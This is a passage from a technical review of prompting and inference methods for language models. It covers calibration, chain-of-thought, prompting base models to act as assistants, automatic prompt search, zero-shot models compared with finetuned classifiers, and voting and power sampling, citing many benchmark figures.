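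Batch calibration also avoids the need for a truly empty input. As *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out, a model asked whether "N/A" follows from "N/A" may reasonably lean towards yes. But subtracting the average assumes the batch has a fair mix of classes. The test sets in Guo and Yuan's study were evenly balanced. If 95% of the inputs belong to one class, the method will assign some of them to the wrong class.

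Other recent results also count against using the old corrections by default. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) that contextual calibration lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.9 points on rating and classification tasks. Qian, Samuel and colleagues found in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) that PMI was often the best scoring rule for distinguishing the performance of models with 2 billion weights from chance, but rarely the best for three models with 7 to 9 billion. The corrections also need the probability of every label. Many commercial services return no probabilities, or only those of the 20 most likely tokens, so their users usually have to let the model write out its answer.

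### Asking for reasoning before the answer

A model that answers immediately must get the result right in its first few tokens, while one that writes out intermediate steps first conditions its answer on them. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got models to write these steps without worked examples by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. They then appended the model's reasoning to the prompt and asked for the final answer. With an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic problems of MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy on MultiArith varied with the wording of the added phrase, from 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" to 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically".

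Chain-of-thought prompting helps much less outside mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

Most leading models now reason without an instruction to do so, because they have been trained to with reinforcement learning. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested such models on graduate-level science questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction raised the average scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3%, lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 3%, and made responses 20% to 80% slower. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a review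 of prompting methods, cites a larger loss on a range of cognitive psychology tasks, where such instructions made reasoning models significantly worse and also cost models without reasoning training some accuracy.

The more useful control for these models is the effort setting, which determines how much they reason. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Increasing the effort from 25 to 100 raised the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. A comparison of two methods should therefore use the same effort setting for both.

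### Making a base model behave like an assistant

A base model may continue a question with more questions, and instruction tuning is the usual remedy. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how much this tuning changes. They had an instruction-tuned model write a response, always taking its most probable token, then checked where the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, connecting words and safety warnings, and became rarer later in the response.

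Lin and colleagues concluded that the tuning mainly teaches a way of writing, which a prompt could supply. Their method, URIAL, places a short description of a helpful assistant and three fixed example conversations before the user's question. It is few-shot rather than zero-shot, but the same three examples serve every task, so a user needs no labels for a new one. GPT-4 graded the responses to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5:

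| Model | Base model with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The token comparison overstates how well base models write on their own, because the base model predicts each token from text the tuned model has already written. If 8% of positions differ clearly, a 200-token response contains about 16 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and each could change the rest of the response. The model that grades the responses may also give higher grades to the polished style shown in the examples.

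Hao Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, an established conversation benchmark, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* Base models with URIAL scored below their instruction-tuned versions, especially when the base model was strong. Adding more examples did not reliably help. Carefully selected examples narrowed the gap without closing it, and the sampling settings mattered a great deal. When only a few examples were available, putting them in the prompt was a reasonable alternative to finetuning on them. A short prompt can therefore give a base model much of an assistant's manner, but the prompted models still did not match well-tuned assistants over a whole conversation.

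### Searching for a prompt automatically

A program can also look for a better prompt by trying many. In GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) presented in *GEPA*, a language model rewrites the prompt after reading a record of what went wrong. The user supplies a first prompt, some training inputs, a second set of inputs for comparing prompts, and a way to score each answer. The program keeps a pool of prompts and repeats four steps:

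1. It picks a prompt from among those with the best score on at least one comparison input, favouring prompts that lead on many. A prompt that handles an unusual kind of input well can thus survive a mediocre average.
2. It runs the prompt on a few training inputs and records the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. It gives this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new prompt.
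4. It runs the new prompt on the same few inputs. If the score improves, the program tests the prompt on the whole comparison set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using Qwen3-8B on four tasks that included answering questions from several documents and following precise instructions. GRPO trained low-rank adapters with 24,000 rollouts (complete scored attempts at one input) per task, while GEPA reached its best results with 678 to 6,858. GEPA scored 2.7 to 19 points higher on the four tasks, with an average lead of about 10. A revised version of the paper, with six tasks, reports an average lead of 6 points.

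GEPA is efficient partly because an error message or a written diagnosis contains far more information than the single number GRPO learns from. However, counting rollouts understates the compute GEPA uses, because it leaves out the model calls that write new prompts. The results show that prompt search can beat reinforcement learning when rollouts are limited, but a longer GRPO run might have gained more.

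GEPA changes no weights, but it needs labels or another way to score answers, such as a test suite or a second model, because every step depends on scores. Without labels, the search will exploit any mistakes in the scorer used instead.

Labels do not guarantee that the search will help, either. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, tried the optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3-32B on three tasks with 100 to 351 labels. Both scored below a plain zero-shot prompt on all three. On legal clauses, the zero-shot prompt had a macro-F1 of 57.1, against 52.4 for GEPA and 47.2 for MIPROv2. On fine-grained academic subjects, the scores were 56.6, 32.7 and 35.9. Gupta and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best out of these two. Their explanation is still plausible: better general instructions do not show a model how a particular catalogue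 separates two similar categories. Their own method uses labelled errors to find pairs of categories that the model confuses, then has a model write a rule for each pair. It scored 58.9 and 57.7 on the same two tasks, barely above the zero-shot prompt.

### Signs that a prompt is failing

The most obvious warning sign is a large difference in results between prompts that ask for the same thing. When Holtzman and colleagues ran the largest GPT-3 with 15 prompts for one sentiment task, its average accuracy was 72.5% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. PMI reduced the standard deviation only to 14.0, so correcting the label bias did not remove the sensitivity to wording. Scoring rules can also disagree. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that plain probability, the average per token and PMI picked the same option only about 58% to 63% of the time. Qian and colleagues found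 that using several prompts generally gave more reliable measurements than using one. A user without labels can at least run several prompts and see how often the predictions change.

Reversing the labels is another check that needs no answer key. Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked ten frontier models to rate film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then reversed the scale so that 1 meant very positive. After they translated the ratings back, between 8.5% and 19.5% had changed. GPT-5.4's ratings changed least, and those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick changed most. The prompts contained 25 worked examples. Across the study's datasets, leaving examples out made Qwen3-8B more accurate but also more sensitive to the reversal.

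When two runs disagree about an input, at most one of them is right. If a share f of the predictions changes, the average accuracy of the two runs therefore can't exceed 1 − f/2, or about 90% when f is 19.5%. A small share of changes doesn't show that the model is accurate, since it can give the same wrong answer both times. Some changes come from random sampling alone. At a temperature of 0.7, reversing the scale changed significantly more answers than rerunning the same prompt for only six of the ten models.

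Accuracy close to guessing is harder to notice, because the answers may look sensible. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked Llama 3 base models to judge whether a claim was true, whether a maths solution was correct, and which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Even with a highly optimised prompt that Anthropic had used to turn base models into assistants, accuracy was often no better than chance. The same models did much better when finetuned on correct labels, so much of the problem was that the prompt had not made the task clear. A user who sees such a score could try an instruction-tuned model or add worked examples.

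## Zero-shot models against finetuned classifiers

Text classification, the task of sorting texts into fixed categories, is well suited to comparing zero-shot use with finetuning because both produce a label that an evaluator can check against a human one. The finetuned model is usually an encoder, a fairly small network like Google's BERT that reads a whole text and returns a probability for each category without generating text.

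By 2024, studies usually found that a finetuned encoder with enough labelled data beat a much larger model used zero-shot. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) cites Bucher and Martini (2024) as one source for this view. Newer comparisons use stronger zero-shot models and mostly agree where labels are plentiful, but the encoders' lead ranges from nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the task.

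### From sentiment to specialised categories

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with finetuned encoders on texts in English and five South Slavic languages. The tasks were to classify sentences from parliamentary speeches by sentiment (three labels), web pages by genre (eight), news by topic (17) and parliamentary speeches by topic (22). The zero-shot prompts included a short description of each label.

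Most zero-shot models matched or beat an encoder trained on 13,000 labelled sentences at classifying sentiment. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model consistently scored lower. The encoders beat most zero-shot models on genre and topic. Across all 14 test sets, GPT-5 had the best average rank (2.29 out of ten), followed by GPT-4o (2.36) and the encoders (3.21). Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest that general knowledge is enough to recognise sentiment, while genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines that a model learns better from examples.

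The topic results are weaker support for this than they seem, because no human labelled the training data. The encoder for parliamentary topics learned from about 30,000 speeches that GPT-4o had labelled zero-shot, and the one for news topics learned from 15,000 articles that a language model had labelled. These encoders' lead over most zero-shot models may only show that the language models labelled the training data well. The genre encoder learned from 1,772 human labels and had a clear lead on the South Slavic texts. But each of those test sets has only 80 texts, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 4.5 points, and the researchers had left out many of the harder examples.

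The gap was larger in a study of political violence. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) used the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types. An event can have several types, and a prediction counts as correct only if it gets them all right. Meher finetuned a general-purpose encoder, Confli-mBERT, on 170,623 events from before 2017 and compared it with other models on 2,000 later ones. Confli-mBERT classified 75.8% of the later events correctly, and ConfliBERT, an encoder pretrained on texts about conflict, classified 79.7% correctly. The best zero-shot model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 65.9%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 with 56.5%. Three open models with 8 to 14 billion weights scored between 31% and 52%.

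Meher emphasises that the small finetuned models beat models 100 to 6,000 times larger. The upper figure compares ConfliBERT's 110 million weights with DeepSeek V3.2's estimated 685 billion. Meher guessed the sizes of the Gemini and Claude models. Only the small models had learned from the labelled events, so the comparison is stronger evidence that those labels help than that size doesn't matter.

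The overall scores also hide large differences between categories. On bombings, Gemini's F1 score was 95 out of 100, about the same as the encoders'. On the category "Unknown", the three commercial models scored between 3 and 9, while the two encoders scored 61 and 65. The label gives little idea of when the database's coders use it. On the full test set of 37,709 events, ConfliBERT correctly identified 2,381 "Unknown" attacks, or 6.3% of all events. If Gemini missed nearly all of them, this category alone would account for about six of the 14 points between the two models.

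Gemini also had a higher macro-F1 than Confli-mBERT, 60.2 against 58.0. Confli-mBERT did poorly on hijackings, barricade incidents and unarmed assaults, even though it had been trained on between 600 and 950 examples of each, and this lowered its score because macro-F1 weights every class equally. A user who cares about rare events might therefore have preferred Gemini to Confli-mBERT, though not to ConfliBERT. Meher used the cheaper commercial models and tried only one prompt, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, so zero-shot models could probably do better than they did in this study.

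### Labels with an unexpected meaning

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how well models classify responses to misinformation. They collected 900 Reddit comments on three claims that fact-checkers had rated false or mostly false, including the claim that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. The comments are split equally between "belief", "fact-check" and "other". In each of five rounds, the researchers trained encoders on 720 comments and tested them on the remaining 180. The zero-shot models had to choose between "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

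| Model | Belief | Fact-check | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, finetuned | 52 | 71 | 64 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32 | 59 | 53 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 54 | 55 | 42 |

The gap is widest on "belief". Lee and colleagues attribute this to the often emotional or sarcastic language of such comments, and to safety training that may make Sonnet less likely to accuse someone of spreading misinformation. Sonnet refused to answer on only five of the 900 comments, so refusals themselves had little effect.

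The study's definition of "belief" probably matters more. For the water claim, the category covered public outrage, anger at billionaires and calls to action. For the claim that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach, it also covered ridicule and political humour. Few people would describe a joke about Trump as spreading misinformation, so the output of a model that applies the label literally will often differ from the annotators' labels.

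Lee and colleagues also tried labels written for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water story. Sonnet's macro-F1 rose from 38 to 65 on that claim, from 46 to 52 on the bleach claim and from 41 to 54 on a claim about gang tattoos, compared with RoBERTa's 69, 62 and 56. The average gap between the two models shrank from 20 points to 5 with no change to Sonnet's weights. But the researchers had written the new labels after reading the annotated comments, so the improvement depended on labelled data.

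*Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors in sorting Walmart survey responses into 16 topics. A RoBERTa encoder trained on 21,000 labelled responses had an F1 of 96, compared with 79 for zero-shot GPT-3.5 and 83 for GPT-3.5 with its best set of examples. The researchers examined 100 responses that the encoder got right and GPT-3.5 got wrong. In 42 cases, GPT-3.5 had chosen too general a topic. For example, it put a request for information about working hours under "Communicate" instead of "Shifts". Another 35 responses were very short or required knowledge of the company's categories, such as "Snack", which belonged under "Benefits".

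GPT-3.5 was long out of date when this paper appeared in October 2026. Its average rank in Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' comparison was ninth out of ten, so the 17-point gap is weak evidence about current models. The snack example is less dated, because even a much stronger model would have to guess where this company files snacks.

### How many labels finetuning needs

A user who has no labels may still be able to collect some, and then needs to know how many would make finetuning worthwhile. Iqbal and colleagues measured this for Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that generates no text and instead returns a probability for each option the user supplies. They trained an encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, on 100 to 5,000 labelled examples and on the full training set, and a low-rank adapter for the language model Qwen3.5-4B on 100, 500 and 2,500. For each number of labels b, they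 computed the lead over Jev on the same test items:

Δ(b) = average macro-F1 after training on b labels − Jev's macro-F1

The average is over several training runs. Finetuning overtakes Jev at the smallest b tested for which the whole 95% interval around Δ(b) is above zero. The true crossing point therefore lies between that b and the next smaller one tested.

| Task | Classes | Jev | DeBERTa, full data | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels the adapter needed |
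|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question type | 6 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | 97.8 | 98.0 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

The number rises with the number of classes, partly because each class gets a smaller share of the labels. With 2,500 labels, each class has an average of 833 examples when there are three classes, but only 17 when there are 150. Jev also left less room for improvement on the tasks with many classes, and five datasets are too few to separate the two effects.

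The adapter needed far fewer labels than DeBERTa on the larger tasks. With 100 labels on the 150-class task, DeBERTa was 76.3 points behind Jev, while the adapter was 2.6 points behind. Fifty of the classes had no training example, so DeBERTa could not learn them, whereas Qwen's prompt listed the options even before training. Someone with a few hundred labels and many categories would therefore do better to finetune a language model than an encoder.

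These numbers need several qualifications. On the two assistant tasks, every model chose from 18 to 22 options that always included the correct one. In practice, an earlier step would have to narrow down the full list, and a simple program that Iqbal and colleagues built for this missed the correct group 6% to 7% of the time. They also used a separate labelled set of 498 to 2,994 examples to choose settings and checkpoints, and did not count it in b. When they instead held out a fifth of each budget for this, DeBERTa's results in the table did not change, but the adapter only matched Jev on the 150-class task. A zero-shot model stronger than Jev would raise all the numbers, and the study included no leading chat models.

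Gupta and colleagues provide a second set of figures, for 351 product categories from the online shop Flipkart. Their framework of written rules for confusable categories does not change the weights of Qwen3-32B, but it also uses labels, since the rules come from the model's errors on labelled examples. The table compares its macro-F1 with that of two finetuned encoders and gives the average number of labelled examples per class in brackets.

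| Training data used | ModernBERT | RoBERTa | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 3) | 23.2 | 31.8 | 70.2 |
| 25% (about 9) | 44.0 | 47.7 | 69.9 |
| 50% (about 18) | 69.8 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| 100% (about 35) | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

The encoders matched the framework at about 18 examples per class (about 6,000 labels in total) and beat it with the full training set. With a tenth of the data, they were nearly useless. The framework had the same labelled examples but used a far larger model, which could already interpret category names like "Women's Ethnic Wear".

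Most of the framework's strength with scarce data seems to come from that model rather than from the labels. Its score did not improve when the data increased from 10% to 50%. In a plain zero-shot method, a search program finds the 20 category names most similar to the product and Qwen3-32B picks one. This method scored 72.3 without any labels, more than the framework did with up to half the data. It scored 66.7 with ten names, and a user without labels wouldn't know how many names to use. Still, someone with three labelled examples per category has little reason to finetune an encoder, and may do just as well by keeping the labels for testing.

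On two other datasets, finetuning scored far higher than any method that left the weights unchanged. RoBERTa scored 80.4 at classifying texts into 134 academic subjects after training on about 33,000 texts, and 78.1 at classifying legal clauses into 100 types after training on 60,000. The framework and the plain zero-shot prompt both scored below 60 on these tasks.

Finetuned encoders also depend more on the test data resembling the training data. When Gupta and colleagues cut the Flipkart product titles to their first four to eight words, RoBERTa lost 43 points and ModernBERT lost 57, while the framework lost 18. A user whose inputs change over time would need new labels to notice such a drop, and probably more labels to fix it.

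### Putting the codebook in the prompt

Many of these results fit the explanation that zero-shot models do well when a label has its ordinary meaning, as with "bombing", and badly when a codebook defines it differently. A codebook is a manual for human coders, with definitions of each category and rules for borderline cases. If this explanation is right, adding the codebook to the prompt should help, especially where the label's name is a poor guide to its definition.

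*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 1,033 examples from news reports about political events. Each example names two actors, and the model has to classify what one did to the other. The codebook distinguishes between announcing an action, carrying it out and ending it. Announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as "Threaten", staging one as "Protest", and ending one after negotiations as "Yield". A model that labels every hunger strike "Protest" will get two of these three wrong.

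The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One prompt gave only the label names, and another added an enriched codebook with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. They also scored the answers after merging the 15 categories into four and into two. The table shows average macro-F1.

| Classes | Label names only | Enriched codebook | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
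| 2 (cooperation or conflict) | 89.3 | 91.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 (each either verbal or material) | 59.7 | 80.8 | 21.1 |
| 15 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 17.6 |

The codebook barely helped with cooperation and conflict, which are close to their everyday meanings, but helped a great deal with the finer categories, partly because the two-class score was already high. It closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score with two classes, 52% with four and 32% with 15. By this measure it helped most with four classes, where the model has to separate words from deeds, so the number of classes alone does not explain the pattern. Short definitions without the examples and extra rules raised the 15-class score to 57.4, about two thirds of the full gain.

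A model may not follow a codebook included in its prompt. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries without changing their wording, 21.2% of the predictions changed on a subset of 312 examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve the scores. An older system reached 82.4 on the 15 classes, 19 points above the best prompt, without any training on the task. Its developers had rewritten the codebook by hand as statements for a model to test against each text and had programmed the order of decisions. For small models, at least, the problem seems to be more difficulty applying a long list of rules than a lack of the information in it. He and colleagues did not test larger models or finetune a classifier on the same task, so their study does not measure how far a codebook narrows the gap between prompting and finetuning.

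Jev's results show that a zero-shot model does not always perform well when the labels are everyday terms. Jev was 12 points behind the fully trained DeBERTa on financial sentiment, with labels such as "positive" and "negative", and 19 points behind on hate speech. It performed about as well as DeBERTa at classifying 150 kinds of request. The financial labels reflect an investor's point of view, so a sentence that sounds like good news may count as neutral. Neutral sentences made up 59.5% of the labelled examples, but Jev assigned that class an average probability of only 41.0%. On the hate speech dataset, Jev and two similar models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, although it made up 30.9% of the examples. Contextual calibration, the correction for biased label words, lowered every zero-shot model's macro-F1 on both datasets.

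The explanation therefore holds better if it refers to how the annotators separated the categories, whatever the labels are called. This is harder to judge in advance, but a user can get some idea by labelling a few dozen texts according to the codebook and checking where the model's labels differ.

### Errors in the human labels

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. Lee and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 16.6% of the Reddit comments. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so on average an annotator mislabelled at least 8.3% of the comments. Even a perfect model would lose points against such labels. In the South Slavic study, annotators' agreement on the parliamentary sentences was between 0.53 and 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667.

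Consistent annotation errors favour finetuning. If annotators always treat sarcasm as belief, a classifier trained on their labels learns to do the same and scores well on test items that share the mistake, while a zero-shot model loses points for a reading that may be more accurate. Random errors in the training labels put finetuning at a disadvantage. When Gupta and colleagues replaced 20% of the Flipkart training labels with wrong ones, RoBERTa fell from 81.7 to 61.0, while their framework fell only from 76.7 to 72.1.

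An evaluator can check for this by sampling texts on which the zero-shot and finetuned models disagree and asking an expert to judge them without seeing which model gave which label. If the expert often sides with the zero-shot model against the original annotation, the measured gap is larger than the true gap.

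## Sampling many answers and choosing among them

A user with enough compute can sample several responses to each question and keep one answer. Without labels, the user has to choose based on the model's own responses and their probabilities. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while best-of-N selection and power sampling favour responses to which the model assigns a high probability. In the studies that compared the two approaches directly, voting usually did better, but it needs final answers that a program can match.

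### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, suits tasks with short final answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The reasoning can differ between responses because only the final answers are compared.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

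10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 60% the vote is right 68% of the time, and at p = 40% it is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If half the questions on a test have p = 60% and the other half have p = 40%, a single sample and a vote both score 50%.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority. If it has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each, it will usually win, and almost always when there are many samples. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable final answer, so accuracy approaches the share of questions for which that answer is correct. Once accuracy levels off, more samples only raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

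Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often sampling produces a correct answer that the majority vote doesn't choose. They sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition problems from three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion weights. The vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%, so perfect selection would have added 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the 16 responses included the correct answer 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%), which means that more than half of the wrong votes probably had no correct answer to select.

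Ma and Zhang also tried to correct the vote by collecting eight more answers and switching if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the same model simply answered eight more times, this changed very little with a threshold of five or six matching answers, and nothing with seven or eight. Having the model write eight programs and running them worked better. Switching when at least six programs agreed corrected 2.59 answers per 100 and made no right answers wrong. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.81 and made 0.67 wrong. This method uses no labels, because the model writes the programs itself, but it only suits questions that a program can answer.

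A stronger model could also correct some of the weakest model's votes. But a plain vote over the stronger model's eight answers scored higher than this combination, which also used 16 responses from the weakest model. The correction rules are worth considering only after a user has switched to the best model available.

### Choosing by the model's own probability

Sampled essays, proofs and programs rarely match word for word, so it is hard to count matching answers and pick the most common one. Best-of-N selection avoids this by sampling N responses, scoring each one and returning the one with the highest score. The score can come from a test suite or a second model, but the simplest label-free score is the log-probability that the generating model assigns to its own response.

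Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain in computational terms how a model's output can improve with no new information. A program can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. A model may therefore seldom produce the response that scores highest by its own measure. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for shifting the model towards responses that score highly on such a measure. Sharpening improves accuracy only if those responses are also more often correct, which has to be checked for each model and task.

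Their theory shows when sampling is needed. Let y* be the most probable response to a prompt. If its probability is above one half, greedy decoding always finds it. Each opening stretch of y* is at least as probable as the whole, so its probability is also above one half, and the next token of y* is therefore always more probable than any alternative. If the probability of y* is below one half, greedy decoding can miss it, because the most probable first token may lead only to individually improbable responses.

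Sampling can still find y*, at a price that depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x)

For a single prompt, 1/p(y* | x) is the average number of draws needed to get y*. Huang and colleagues proved that any method that only samples responses and looks at their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C in the worst case. C can be extremely large for long responses, because even the most probable wording may be very rare. They therefore extended the theory to responses that are nearly as probable as y*, which are much easier to find.

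In their experiments, choosing among up to 50 samples by log-probability beat taking a single sample at temperature 1 for every model and task. It beat greedy decoding for many combinations of model and task, but not all. Accuracy usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases it fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was a weak model whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. The other was that plain log-probability favours short responses, just as it favours short labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct lost accuracy on GSM8K because the selected responses left out useful reasoning.

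Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces the preference for short responses. Choosing answers by this score or by majority vote generally gave larger gains than choosing by the plain log-probability. Nearly every model produced at least one correct answer in 50 samples, but random guessing would have done the same on several of the tasks, which had only two or four possible answers.

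### Power sampling and low temperature

Best-of-N has no fixed target, since its output depends on N. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing from a specific distribution instead, in which the probability of each complete response is proportional to the model's own probability raised to a power α:

π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z

Z is the sum of p(y | x)^α over all possible responses. At α = 1, the distribution is the ordinary model's. At α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable, and as α grows without limit, the probability of y* approaches 1.

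Lowering the temperature to 1/α looks like the same operation, because it also raises probabilities to the power α. But it does so one token at a time and rescales after each:

r(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here Z_t is the sum of the powered probabilities of all possible tokens at step t. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the two distributions are equal only if the product of these sums is the same for every response. The product usually differs between responses. With α = 4, Z_t is about 0.81 when one token has a probability of 95%, but only 0.125 when two tokens have 50% each. Low-temperature sampling divides by these sums, so it gives more weight than power sampling does to responses that pass through uncertain steps.

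A small example adapted from Karan and Du shows the difference. Suppose that α = 4 and a model can write only three responses: ab with probability 0.40, ba with 0.30 and bb with 0.30.

| First token | Model's probability | Weight under power sampling | Weight at low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.40⁴ = 0.0256 | 0.40⁴ = 0.0256 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴ = 0.0162 | 0.60⁴ = 0.1296 |

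The most probable response in this example is *ab*. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and then adds the results for responses that start the same way, so it starts with *a* 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the fourth power, so it starts with *a* only 16% of the time, less often than the unmodified model does.

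Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning because one bad choice can commit a model to a line of argument with no good continuation. They show more generally that power sampling favors a token with one certain continuation over a token whose probability is spread evenly over N continuations, even if the second token is up to N^(1 − 1/α) times as probable. With α = 4 and N = 100, that is about 32 times.

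The same property can be a disadvantage if, for example, a hundred continuations all write out the same correct solution in different ways. Majority voting would add them together, while power sampling treats each one as a separate, improbable response.

### How the sampler works

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio of two probabilities. Their version builds a response in blocks of B = 192 tokens:

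1. The model extends the text by one block at temperature 1/α.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the current block.
3. The program either keeps the old text y or replaces it with the rewritten text y′.
4. After ten such rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

The probability of accepting a rewrite is

min(1, [p(y′) / p(y)]^α × q(y | y′) / q(y′ | y))

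where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current text is y. The first ratio favours probable text, and Z has cancelled out of it. The second corrects for the fact that the model proposes some rewrites more often than others. Because the rewrites come from the model at temperature 1/α, most of the formula cancels too. What remains is the product of the Z_t values along the new passage, divided by the same product along the old one. A rewrite in which the model was more confident at each step is always accepted, and a less confident one is accepted only sometimes.

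With enough rewrites, the results would follow the power distribution exactly, but ten per block may be far too few. They are also expensive. An average rewrite replaces half of the text so far, so with N rewrites per block, a response of T tokens requires about

N × T² / (4B)

generated tokens. Dividing by T gives the cost relative to ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, the average response had 679 tokens, so Karan and Du put the cost at 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.84 times normal. The formula leaves out some smaller terms that matter for short responses. Adding up the rewrites for the four blocks of a 679-token response gives about 13 times normal. The relative cost also rises with length. By the same formula, a 6,500-token response of the kind that reasoning models write would cost 85 times as much as an ordinary one, unless the blocks were made longer.

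### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling at α = 4 with versions of the same models that they trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. The other benchmarks in the table are HumanEval, the 164 programming problems from the Codex study, and GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Scores are the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final response per problem.

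| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, temperature 1 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, temperature 1 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
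| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct**, temperature 1 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

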